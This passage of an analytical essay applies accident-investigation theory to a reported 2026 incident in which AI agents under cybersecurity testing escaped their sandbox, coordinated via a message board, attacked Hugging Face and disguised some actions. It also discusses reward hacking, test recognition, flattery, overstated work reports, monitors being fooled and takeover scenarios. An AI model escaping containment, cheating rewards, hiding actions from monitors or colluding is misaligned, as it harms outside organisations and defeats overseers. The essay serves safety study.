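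| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | 4 days before | Unsafe action based on a wrong process model |
| 8 to 13 July | Nobody noticed that agents were back on the internet, or that they were attacking Hugging Face | 3 days before to 2 days after | Feedback absent |
| 17 July | A day after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | 6 days after | Wrong process model |
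| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, connected them with the break-in and told Hugging Face | 8 to 9 days after | Right action, too late |

The sighting in May is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI does not say whom the team told, if anyone, or what reply it got. Either the security staff were not told about the sighting, or they were told and gave it too little weight.

### The alert of 27 June

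On 27 June the feedback reached people who could have acted on it. A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using a shared software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

In a test of hacking, this advice is easier to understand than it would be elsewhere. The agents are supposed to attack computers, so many alerts will come from agents doing what they were asked to do. Suppose the agents threaten outside systems in 2 per cent of such tests, and that scanning sets off an alert in 90 per cent of those tests and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. After an alert, the chance that the test is one of the dangerous ones is

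(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3)

or about 6 per cent. But the responders knew more than that an alert had gone off. If only 1 per cent of harmless tests would also involve agents using a shared service to communicate and move around, replacing 0.3 with 0.01 raises the chance to about 65 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why the result of the investigation should have counted for much more than the alert.

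OpenAI has not explained the on-call staff's reasoning. They may have thought the agents were still contained, or been reluctant to interrupt another team's experiment. It is also unclear who made the decision, since OpenAI says only that the staff "advised". The company has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests this was uncertain before. It has also promised to make staff pause a run when they cannot quickly dismiss a serious alert.

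Stopping the run was certainly possible. On 19 July responders began shutting down ExploitGym 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert.

### What the leaders did not know in July

The agents kept using the software store for another week, until their activity made it unavailable late on 4 July. The outage got a much stronger response than the alert had. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident.

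According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize at this point that the message board existed, or how significant the agents' communication was. Responders had already identified the message board eight days earlier. The most unusual part of their finding was lost somewhere between the on-call staff and those leaders, just as the engineers' uncertainty was lost before it reached Columbia's mission managers. OpenAI has not published the messages or meeting notes that might show where this happened.

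Without that part, the event looked like a repairable software fault. The message board was a sign of a different problem, because it showed agents working together to get around obstacles in their tasks. Agents that do this will probably look for another way out after someone closes the first. The agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

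OpenAI does not say that it checked, before resuming the tests, whether the agents would try again. Its understanding changed slowly even after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first saw the intrusion primarily as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had turned to forbidden methods to solve hard tasks.

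### Eleven days without detection

OpenAI had about 76.5 hours between the agents' return to the internet and the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The total delay in the control loop had to be shorter than that to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI began stopping the runs after about 281.5 hours, nearly four times as long.

About 98 per cent of that delay passed before the alert of 19 July, and the response took the last five and a half hours. By then the intrusion had been over for six days, so a faster shutdown alone would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

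The missing feedback was available in principle, because these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI had monitored this reasoning mainly when its staff used models for programming, and less in research tests like this one. The company says the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the system with some knowledge of what it needed to detect. An alert also helps only if it leads to a stop, and the alert on 27 June did not.

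OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion partly by luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in on its systems. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have made the connection on its own.

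### Behaviour that training had rewarded

OpenAI's investigation found cases in which reinforcement learning had rewarded the kind of behaviour the agents later showed in July. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive score. Another agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice website, but the page it was using had no way to do so. It changed the time by means outside the page and was also rewarded.

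Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. In one of those runs, probing of systems outside the task also became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

A score is feedback about what a model can do, and a copied answer makes it misleading. Managers at Texas City could have distrusted a good injury rate, but in training, software acts on the score automatically, so each undetected cheat makes further cheating more likely. OpenAI says that it had fixed the vast majority of the cheats it observed, and that cheating is hard to distinguish from an acceptable shortcut because users sometimes want shortcuts. It found these examples by reviewing the models' recorded reasoning after the incident,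 but nobody had used those records as feedback during the training.

The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat, because some of its tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some tasks might have no solution, so OpenAI could have removed doubtful tasks or limited how long agents worked on them.

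### Warnings from employees and outside researchers

According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article from September 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives months before the July incident to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed.

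Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster". The Times had seen the messages, so its account is stronger evidence than recollection alone, although it did not publish them in full and is suing OpenAI over copyright. In any large company, somebody has probably warned about almost any fault that later causes trouble, but this warning was more specific than most because it concerned the monitoring of models under test, where feedback was missing in July.

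The employees did get an answer, although the headline says that OpenAI ignored them. They could object and be heard, as Boisjoly could at Thiokol, but they could not delay the tests. Other employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Nobody has publicly established which of them, if any, knew about the alert of 27 June or approved the restart on 7 July.

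Outside researchers also had trouble getting attention. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them 6,500 dollars. In September a report from the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, waited in the official channel until the foundation's analyst contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. They responded well, but a company will miss many warnings if its reporting channel works only for people with friends inside.

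In November, a Reuters article carried by NDTV described older complaints. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Most of these complaints were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they do not show that anyone foresaw agents getting out.

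Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test models, a claim that bears directly on the July incident. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked. If they are right, OpenAI's belief that its sandboxes were sound rested on an out-of-date process model. The company replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work under strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters also reported that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

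### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had overridden a milder warning a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In early May OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. No test measured flattery, so they had no results to support their impression, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

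Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since people often enjoy it. The testers were in a similar position to Boisjoly when NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern. But the damage was much easier to limit, because anyone using ChatGPT could see the fault and complain publicly. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. In July 2026, the people who could see the damage worked at Hugging Face and did not know who was causing it.

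### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour soon after the incident. The researchers came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

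They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company had planned for two, then invited them back twice to answer their questions and give them more complete data. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The review therefore gives an independent account of the agents' actions but not those of OpenAI's staff. Nobody outside the company has published an examination of why the on-call staff let the run continue or why the tests resumed.

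OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the review's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth roughly 400,000 dollars, and it could still lose access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a critical report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Their review is more credible because they disclosed this pressure, though the pressure remains.

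In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the researchers also found that agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two groups may have been looking at different records, but if the researchers' finding also applies to the monitors' logs, OpenAI cannot treat a transcript as a reliable account of what an agent did.

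### Three dismissals and a resignation

In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its review, and Balesni had helped to investigate the incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

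The reasons for the dismissals are still disputed. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang's case involved an executive's e-mail, which she could see because she had helped with recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

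OpenAI answered on 9 October. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter about monitoring and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly complete.

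The evidence of retaliation is much weaker than in David Lochridge's case at OceanGate, where the dismissal letter cited his disagreement over the hull. OpenAI has not published its findings, which may be reasonable in a personnel matter but prevents outsiders from judging them. The three employees have an obvious interest in having their account believed.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from sharing information even if OpenAI's reasons were good. An employee who talks to METR as part of her job knows that a colleague with similar duties was dismissed, but not exactly what he did wrong, so she may say less to be safe. A precise written rule on what staff may share would reduce that effect without requiring OpenAI to discuss the three cases.

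Later in the autumn, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after more than three years. He had led the writing of the safety reports it publishes with each major model. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He blamed a lack of care on the rush from one launch to the next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he also argued that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries, and should draw on safety experts from those fields.

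Robinson's description fits the events of early July, when OpenAI repaired the fault it had found and restarted the tests within two days. But his essay is an informed opinion about the company's culture, and the quoted passages do not identify who made that decision. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had already held back a model in September, when it cancelled the release of its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns that its own researchers had raised. That costly decision suggests that staff warnings can have some effect, at least after a public disaster.

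### Other incidents and the California lawsuit

The Times reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models escaped testing environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that misconfigured tests, some as early as April, had led to break-ins at three organisations. The public learned of the earliest of those tests about three months or more after they took place, whereas OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, ten days after the Hugging Face intrusion began.

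According to the Times, OpenAI has had the most known incidents of this kind, and the most troubling ones. The count may partly reflect how hard each company has looked and how much it has disclosed, just as Edmondson's better hospital teams reported more errors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, said the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI but that its competitors were not much better.

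OpenAI's controls failed again on 20 September, after it had strengthened them. California alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's system detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had cut the detection delay from days to minutes, and most of the remaining delay came after the alert.

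California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public, about a third at most. The cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and OpenAI may still have been reviewing some of them.

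The complaint mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, among others. People who run such systems may not know that an agent has accessed their system until the developer tells them. Helicopter crews near Washington had the same difficulty when they set off collision alarms in airliners without finding out.

The state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of an NBC News report. The state wants an injunction and financial penalties. No court had tested these claims when the state filed them. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek the internal messages from May, June and July, which might show who knew about the message board and who decided to restart the tests.

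## How far the engineering pattern applies to AI developers

The events at OpenAI in 2026 look a good deal like those at NASA and BP, but anyone who compares disasters in search of resemblances will find some. The claim that AI developers in general should expect this kind of trouble needs an argument:

1. Serious accidents in engineering regularly follow a breakdown in feedback or in the authority to stop.
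2. AI developers control their systems through the same kind of structure.
3. AI developers work under the same pressures.
4. AI developers should therefore expect the same failures.

In the conclusion, "failures" may mean lost reports and powerless safety staff, or it may mean disasters. AI developers may well lose reports, as BP and NASA did, yet cause no deaths. Organisations often have poor reporting for years without coming to harm.

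### Hindsight and missing comparisons

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. People who were told an ending tended to think it had been more likely than did people who were told none. This effect largely persisted even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

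Accident investigators know the outcome of the events they study. An investigator who knows that Columbia broke up will find it hard to read an engineer's e-mail about foam as its recipients did, and may mistake an ambiguous message for a clear warning.

Governments also hold inquiries after disasters but hardly ever after uneventful years. Suppose 1,000 organisations run dangerous plants, ten have a disaster, and inquiries find corrupted feedback at nine of them. Whether this suggests a link between corrupted feedback and disasters depends on how common corrupted feedback is among all 1,000.

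| | If 500 organisations have corrupted feedback | If 900 have it |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters where feedback is corrupted | 9 in 500 (1.8%) | 9 in 900 (1%) |
| Disasters where feedback is sound | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| Risk with corrupted feedback, compared with sound feedback | 9 times as high | The same |

The inquiry reports would look identical in both cases. In general, if a share *a* of disasters follows corrupted feedback, and a share *f* of all organisations has it, then corrupted feedback multiplies the risk by

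[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*f* / (1 − *f*)]

Inquiries give a rough estimate of *a*, but nobody knows *f*, which may well be high. For example, BP misread the injury rate at all five of its American refineries, but only one of them exploded in 2005.

### Evidence that survives the objection

The consultants' survey at Texas City and David Lochridge's inspection report on Titan's first hull were both written before the accidents, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Selection is still a problem, because workers at refineries that never exploded may have expressed similar fears in surveys that nobody published.

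In other cases an investigator can work out what a missing signal would have done from the way the equipment works, without comparing similar sites. At Walkerton, a monitor with an automatic shut-off would have closed Well 5 when the chlorine disappeared. This reasoning is most reliable when the signal would have triggered a device. It is less reliable for Columbia, where people would have had to interpret a photograph and then attempt a rescue.

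Studies that include uneventful cases are better still. Tahira Probst's comparison of construction contractors covered companies whether or not they had suffered a disaster, and the Gujarat experiment assigned its audit rules at random. Both measured how honest reports were rather than how often catastrophes happened.

The studies therefore support only a more modest premise, that people with poor incentives tend to produce worse reports and that a defence fails when a report it relies on is missing. This is enough to predict bad reporting at AI developers if they resemble the organisations studied, but not to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because how much bad reporting raises the rate of disasters is unknown.

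### An AI system at the bottom of the hierarchy

Oliver Sourbut, who worked on models of loss-of-control risk at the UK government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, applied Leveson's model to AI in 2026. His simplified diagram has an AI agent and its user at the bottom. Above them are the research and development process that produces the agent and the system for deploying and monitoring it. Company leaders direct both, and "society" (regulators, courts, insurers and public associations) is supposed to constrain the companies.

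For each controller in the diagram, Sourbut asks about sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. These correspond closely to Leveson's four conditions for control. A company that deploys an agent relies mainly on logs to know what the agent is doing, so false logs would hide the agent's behavior from it. A regulator might have good information but too few analysts to understand it, or lobbying might distort its decisions. The public might understand the danger but lack the political or economic power to act.

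Sourbut's most distinctive claim is that a capable AI system can, in principle, influence every level of the hierarchy meant to control it. The table lists his examples by level.

| Level | How AI could weaken control |
|---|---|
| Users | Trickery and coercion |
| Deployment and monitoring | False logs, unauthorised privileges, copies running outside the monitored systems |
| Research and development | Sabotage, poisoned data, hidden backdoors |
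| Company leadership | Automated research, which leaves fewer people to question decisions or report wrongdoing |
| Regulators and courts | Lobbying and legal influence |
| Politics and the public | Propaganda and disruption of public debate |

He therefore describes loss of control as a series of breaches, each making the next easier, with no single decisive moment. Unlike the liquid in an overflowing tank, an AI developer can lobby to weaken the rules that constrain it.

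The evidence for this claim is stronger for monitoring than for regulators and legislatures. Some of the July agents disguised their commands, which is a documented case at the monitoring level. For regulators and legislatures, Sourbut describes only what could happen, and lobbying by companies would be a threat even if their products were harmless.

Automating research can make people less likely to report a dangerous decision outside the company, even if the AI never misbehaves and managers only want to save money. Suppose 50 people know about such a decision and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. If automation leaves five people who know, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. Sourbut also expects AI to strengthen control in some places, for example by helping investigators trace what an agent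 did.

### No agreed limit and no outside approval

The operator of the toxic liquid tank can state his safety constraint in litres. AI developers have nothing so definite for the behaviour of a general-purpose model, and official bodies do not even agree on a definition of losing control. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's code of practice refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, systems must be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The July incident arguably meets the European definition, since OpenAI's agents operated unchecked on the internet for days, but it doesn't meet the report's, because OpenAI shut the tests down within hours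 of the alert on 19 July.

Barrett and colleagues use STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, to list ways a person controlling an AI system could fail. Many of them resemble the failures in Ontario. The safety constraints may be missing because regulation has fallen behind the technology, or they may be too vague to apply. Authorities may relax them after a period without accidents that was only luck. Managers may know that they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because the business depends on it. Other entries concern the process model. A developer may believe it has trained a model to do one thing when the training rewarded something slightly different, and its tests may not distinguish the two.

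The paper suggests that Arrow's theorem, a result about combining people's preferences, may make it mathematically impossible to agree on a set of constraints without some unfairness. This seems a poor explanation for the lack of agreement, because the same theorem applies to aviation, where governments have agreed on many rules.

Barrett and colleagues worked out only one simple case in detail, in which a person controls a single AI-containing system during ordinary operation. They left out groups of interacting agents, the development phase and the layers of management above the controller. The July incident involved more than a thousand agents and happened during testing, so the published list does not cover its central features. The paper's demonstration concerns an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. The paper leaves open whether the method would work for systems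 much more capable than people, though finding that no control structure could keep such a system in check would be useful.

AI developers also work largely without outside approval. In the United States, an AI company doesn't need anything like Boeing's FAA certificate before it trains or tests a model. Developers mostly rely on their own commitments, and KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, that many companies were quietly abandoning some of theirs. In this respect, an AI developer is closer to OceanGate than to Boeing. Boeing's case suggests that outside approval does not guarantee safety, but its absence is a reason to expect more failures in AI than in older industries.

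### Models that affect the reports about them

People can falsify reports about their own work, as the Walkerton operators did, but an honest person with a working instrument could still measure the chlorine in the water and trust the result. This is why inspectors take their own measurements. An advanced AI model may change its behavior in response to being tested, so even an honest evaluator with a sound test may get a misleading result.

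Developers and outside testers have found that some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. In experiments that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they believed someone was evaluating them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that Meta's safety policy lists evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

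Let *m* be the share of ordinary tasks on which a model misbehaves, and *r* the chance that it recognises a test. If it always behaves well when it recognises one, testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of

*m* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *m* is 10 per cent. A model that recognises half of its tests will misbehave in 5 per cent of all tests. If its successor recognises 95 per cent, the figure drops to 0.5 per cent. The developer may credit its safety training with a tenfold improvement, although the new model misbehaves just as often in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars behave differently under test, whereas a model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. The model need not be scheming, as it may only have learned that certain kinds of question call for caution.

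Developers can look for the causes of a model's behaviour in its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Researchers have found passages written in odd shorthand that are hard to follow. Investigators could still understand the July agents' messages, although their wording was strange.

Monitoring can make the reasoning less honest. In his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo asking whether OpenAI would train models to fool its new monitoring system if it stopped the training runs in which it caught an agent hacking and continued the rest. Suppose agents cheat in 100 attempts, openly in 90 and in disguise in ten. If the monitor catches the 90 open cases and the developer discards them, only disguised cheating still earns a reward. An OpenAI researcher replied that many details needed work and that the company was trying to be careful.

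Models also mislead people in more ordinary ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes them overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they have not. This is one researcher's experience rather than a measurement. But AI developers increasingly use models to summarise results and check other models, so a model may weaken a warning before the first human manager sees it.

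### Competition and other pressures

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives AI companies little incentive to adopt safety controls voluntarily. A company that delays a launch for another month of tests bears the full cost of the delay, but its rivals also benefit if the tests prevent a disaster. Boeing faced similar pressure from its promises to airlines while it was developing the 737 MAX.

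Familiarity also weakens people's response to problems. In July 2026, after OpenAI published a frank account of its models' misbehaviour, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that "we have become numb to all this". By his account, people expected models to misbehave and responded only when it caused a practical problem. This resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, although Mowshowitz was giving an impression of the field and had not studied how any company makes decisions.

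Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because a government laboratory with no product to launch had the same kind of failure. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) led to 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. In one of them, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

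AI developers also have a commercial reason for caution that BP lacked, because a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, while a neglected relief valve does not affect the quality of petrol. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described OpenAI's pause in training that summer as ordinary self-interest, since nobody wants to train models that break out of their containers and create legal liability. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered, a large expense if the company only wanted to appear careful. But self-interest mainly guards against failures that the company notices and pays for. It does much less to prevent harm to outsiders or to correct a model that has learned to cheat undetected.

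AI developers face pressures similar, but not identical, to those in the engineering cases. These pressures seem strong enough that developers should expect to lose warnings, misread their tests and hesitate to stop. Whether such failures could end in a catastrophe depends much more on the models.

### Control as setting and getting goals

STAMP defines safety by the limits that must hold, whereas Chin and colleagues start from what people want. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, as long as the goals would not come about anyway. People don't control the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever they do.

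Control in this sense has four requirements. Someone must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The person or organisation must have enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. And the goals of the various parts must be compatible. A company where one manager cuts staff to save money while another hires to raise output does not meet the last requirement, even if both managers are good at their jobs.

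On this definition, every loss of control is a loss by particular people or organizations, at a particular level. In July, OpenAI's engineers lost control of their tests and Hugging Face lost control of some of its data, but OpenAI could still shut everything down once it knew what was happening. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court, for example, the judges may be unable to decide cases properly.

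The definition is so broad that even a broken thermostat would count as a loss of control, so the number of losses would be a poor measure of danger. Chin and colleagues accept this and point out that many losses of control are brief and harmless.

Their framework is more useful for showing how one event can support two explanations. They explain the Challenger accident first as a lack of variety, because the rubber seal could not cope with the cold, and then as a conflict between launching quickly and launching safely. Someone who accepts only the first explanation will redesign the seal and keep the schedule. People disagree about the July incident in much the same way. OpenAI's sandbox was too weak to hold the agents, and their pursuit of a high score also conflicted with staying inside it.

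### Three readings of the July incident

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed the company for the incident. In an Amanpour and Company interview, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said that OpenAI had built agents to attack computers, given them the tools, and put them in an insecure environment without monitoring them. She thought "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the incident. She also argued that talk of rogue machines benefits OpenAI because it makes the models sound powerful and the company blameless. Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, likewise said that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness, since these systems were designed to break into servers.

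Khlaaf slightly overstates the lack of monitoring. A tool flagged the agents on 27 June, but staff let the run continue. This fits her charge of bad management at least as well as a lack of monitoring would. She still takes the danger seriously, and compares AI to nuclear power, where a reaction can run out of control, as it did at Chernobyl, without the plant being intelligent.

Her second criticism is about what the agents had learned to do. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, she blamed "faulty reward functions" in a task that OpenAI had directed its models to perform. In the interview she added that companies train agents to cooperate, and that the training data may have included old message boards where hackers worked together. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* makes a related argument, tracing GPT-4o's flattery of users to the company's use of thumbs-up ratings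 in training. On this reading, the models did have a fault, but one that the company had introduced and could correct.

The agents' messages partly support this reading, because nearly all the tasks they discussed were ones no model had ever solved. But METR and Redwood's investigators found that the agents had discovered a general way to extract the answers. The agents expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained this way, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. Training for cooperation could explain this, as Khlaaf argues. If so, the fault lies in persistence and teamwork, which OpenAI wants its agents to have, and removing the impossible tasks would not be enough to correct it.

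In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company is wrong to regard its problem as mostly prosaic. He grants that monitoring alone could have prevented the attack, and calls its absence a total failure. But he considers monitoring and security only backups for alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers intend. If the models are misaligned, he expects the monitors to fail sooner or later, because somebody may make a stupid mistake, the models may learn to hide their reasoning, or the AI systems doing the monitoring may collude with the ones they watch. His pessimism about backups recalls Charles Perrow's view of complex technology, while Khlaaf, like Leveson, thinks competent engineers could have kept this system within its limits.

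Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity, she said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In her scenario, agents first keep a hidden foothold in an AI company's computers, then draw in newer models and weaken the monitoring. Meanwhile, the company gives them more and more of its work, and governments come to depend on them. In late August 2026, she thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months.

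Khlaaf told Amanpour and Company that the investigators had speculated well beyond their evidence, because they had seen the agents' messages and reasoning but not the system logs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also stressed that METR's review was never meant to be a full investigation of causes. These limits are a good reason for caution about the agents' motives, but they are less of an answer to Cotra's scenario, which depends on what agents do and not on whether they have human-like intentions. The scenario's main weakness is the number of steps it requires. If it needs five, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3 per cent. That figure would be higher if the steps made one another more likely, as Sourbut expects of breaches. Cotra used "50%" to describe how far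 the agents' behaviour had moved, not to estimate how likely a takeover is.

### What each reading predicts

An escape requires an agent that tries to get out and a barrier that fails to stop it. If a company runs *N* tests, agents try to escape in a share *a* of them, and the barriers fail in a share *b* of the attempts, the expected number of escapes is

*N* × *a* × *b*

If models tried to escape in 2 per cent of 10,000 tests (*a*) and the barriers failed 5 per cent of the time (*b*), there would be ten escapes. Better sandboxes that failed only 0.5 per cent of the time would cut this to one. Better tasks and rewards would lower *a*. Mowshowitz claims that more capable models will push *b* back up, and that the only lasting remedy is to make models that don't try to escape. The calculation understates the problem when agents communicate, because one that finds a way out can tell hundreds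 of others.

| Explanation of the July incident | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor security and management | Escapes fall after competent repairs and stay low as models improve | Repeated escapes from well-built and closely watched sandboxes |
| Badly specified tasks and rewards | Attempts fall once developers correct the tasks and the training | Frequent attempts on solvable tasks after such corrections |
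| A problem in the models that management cannot remove | Repairs help for a while, then stronger models get round them or hide their attempts | Several generations of stronger models that stay within limits, including in checks they cannot recognise |

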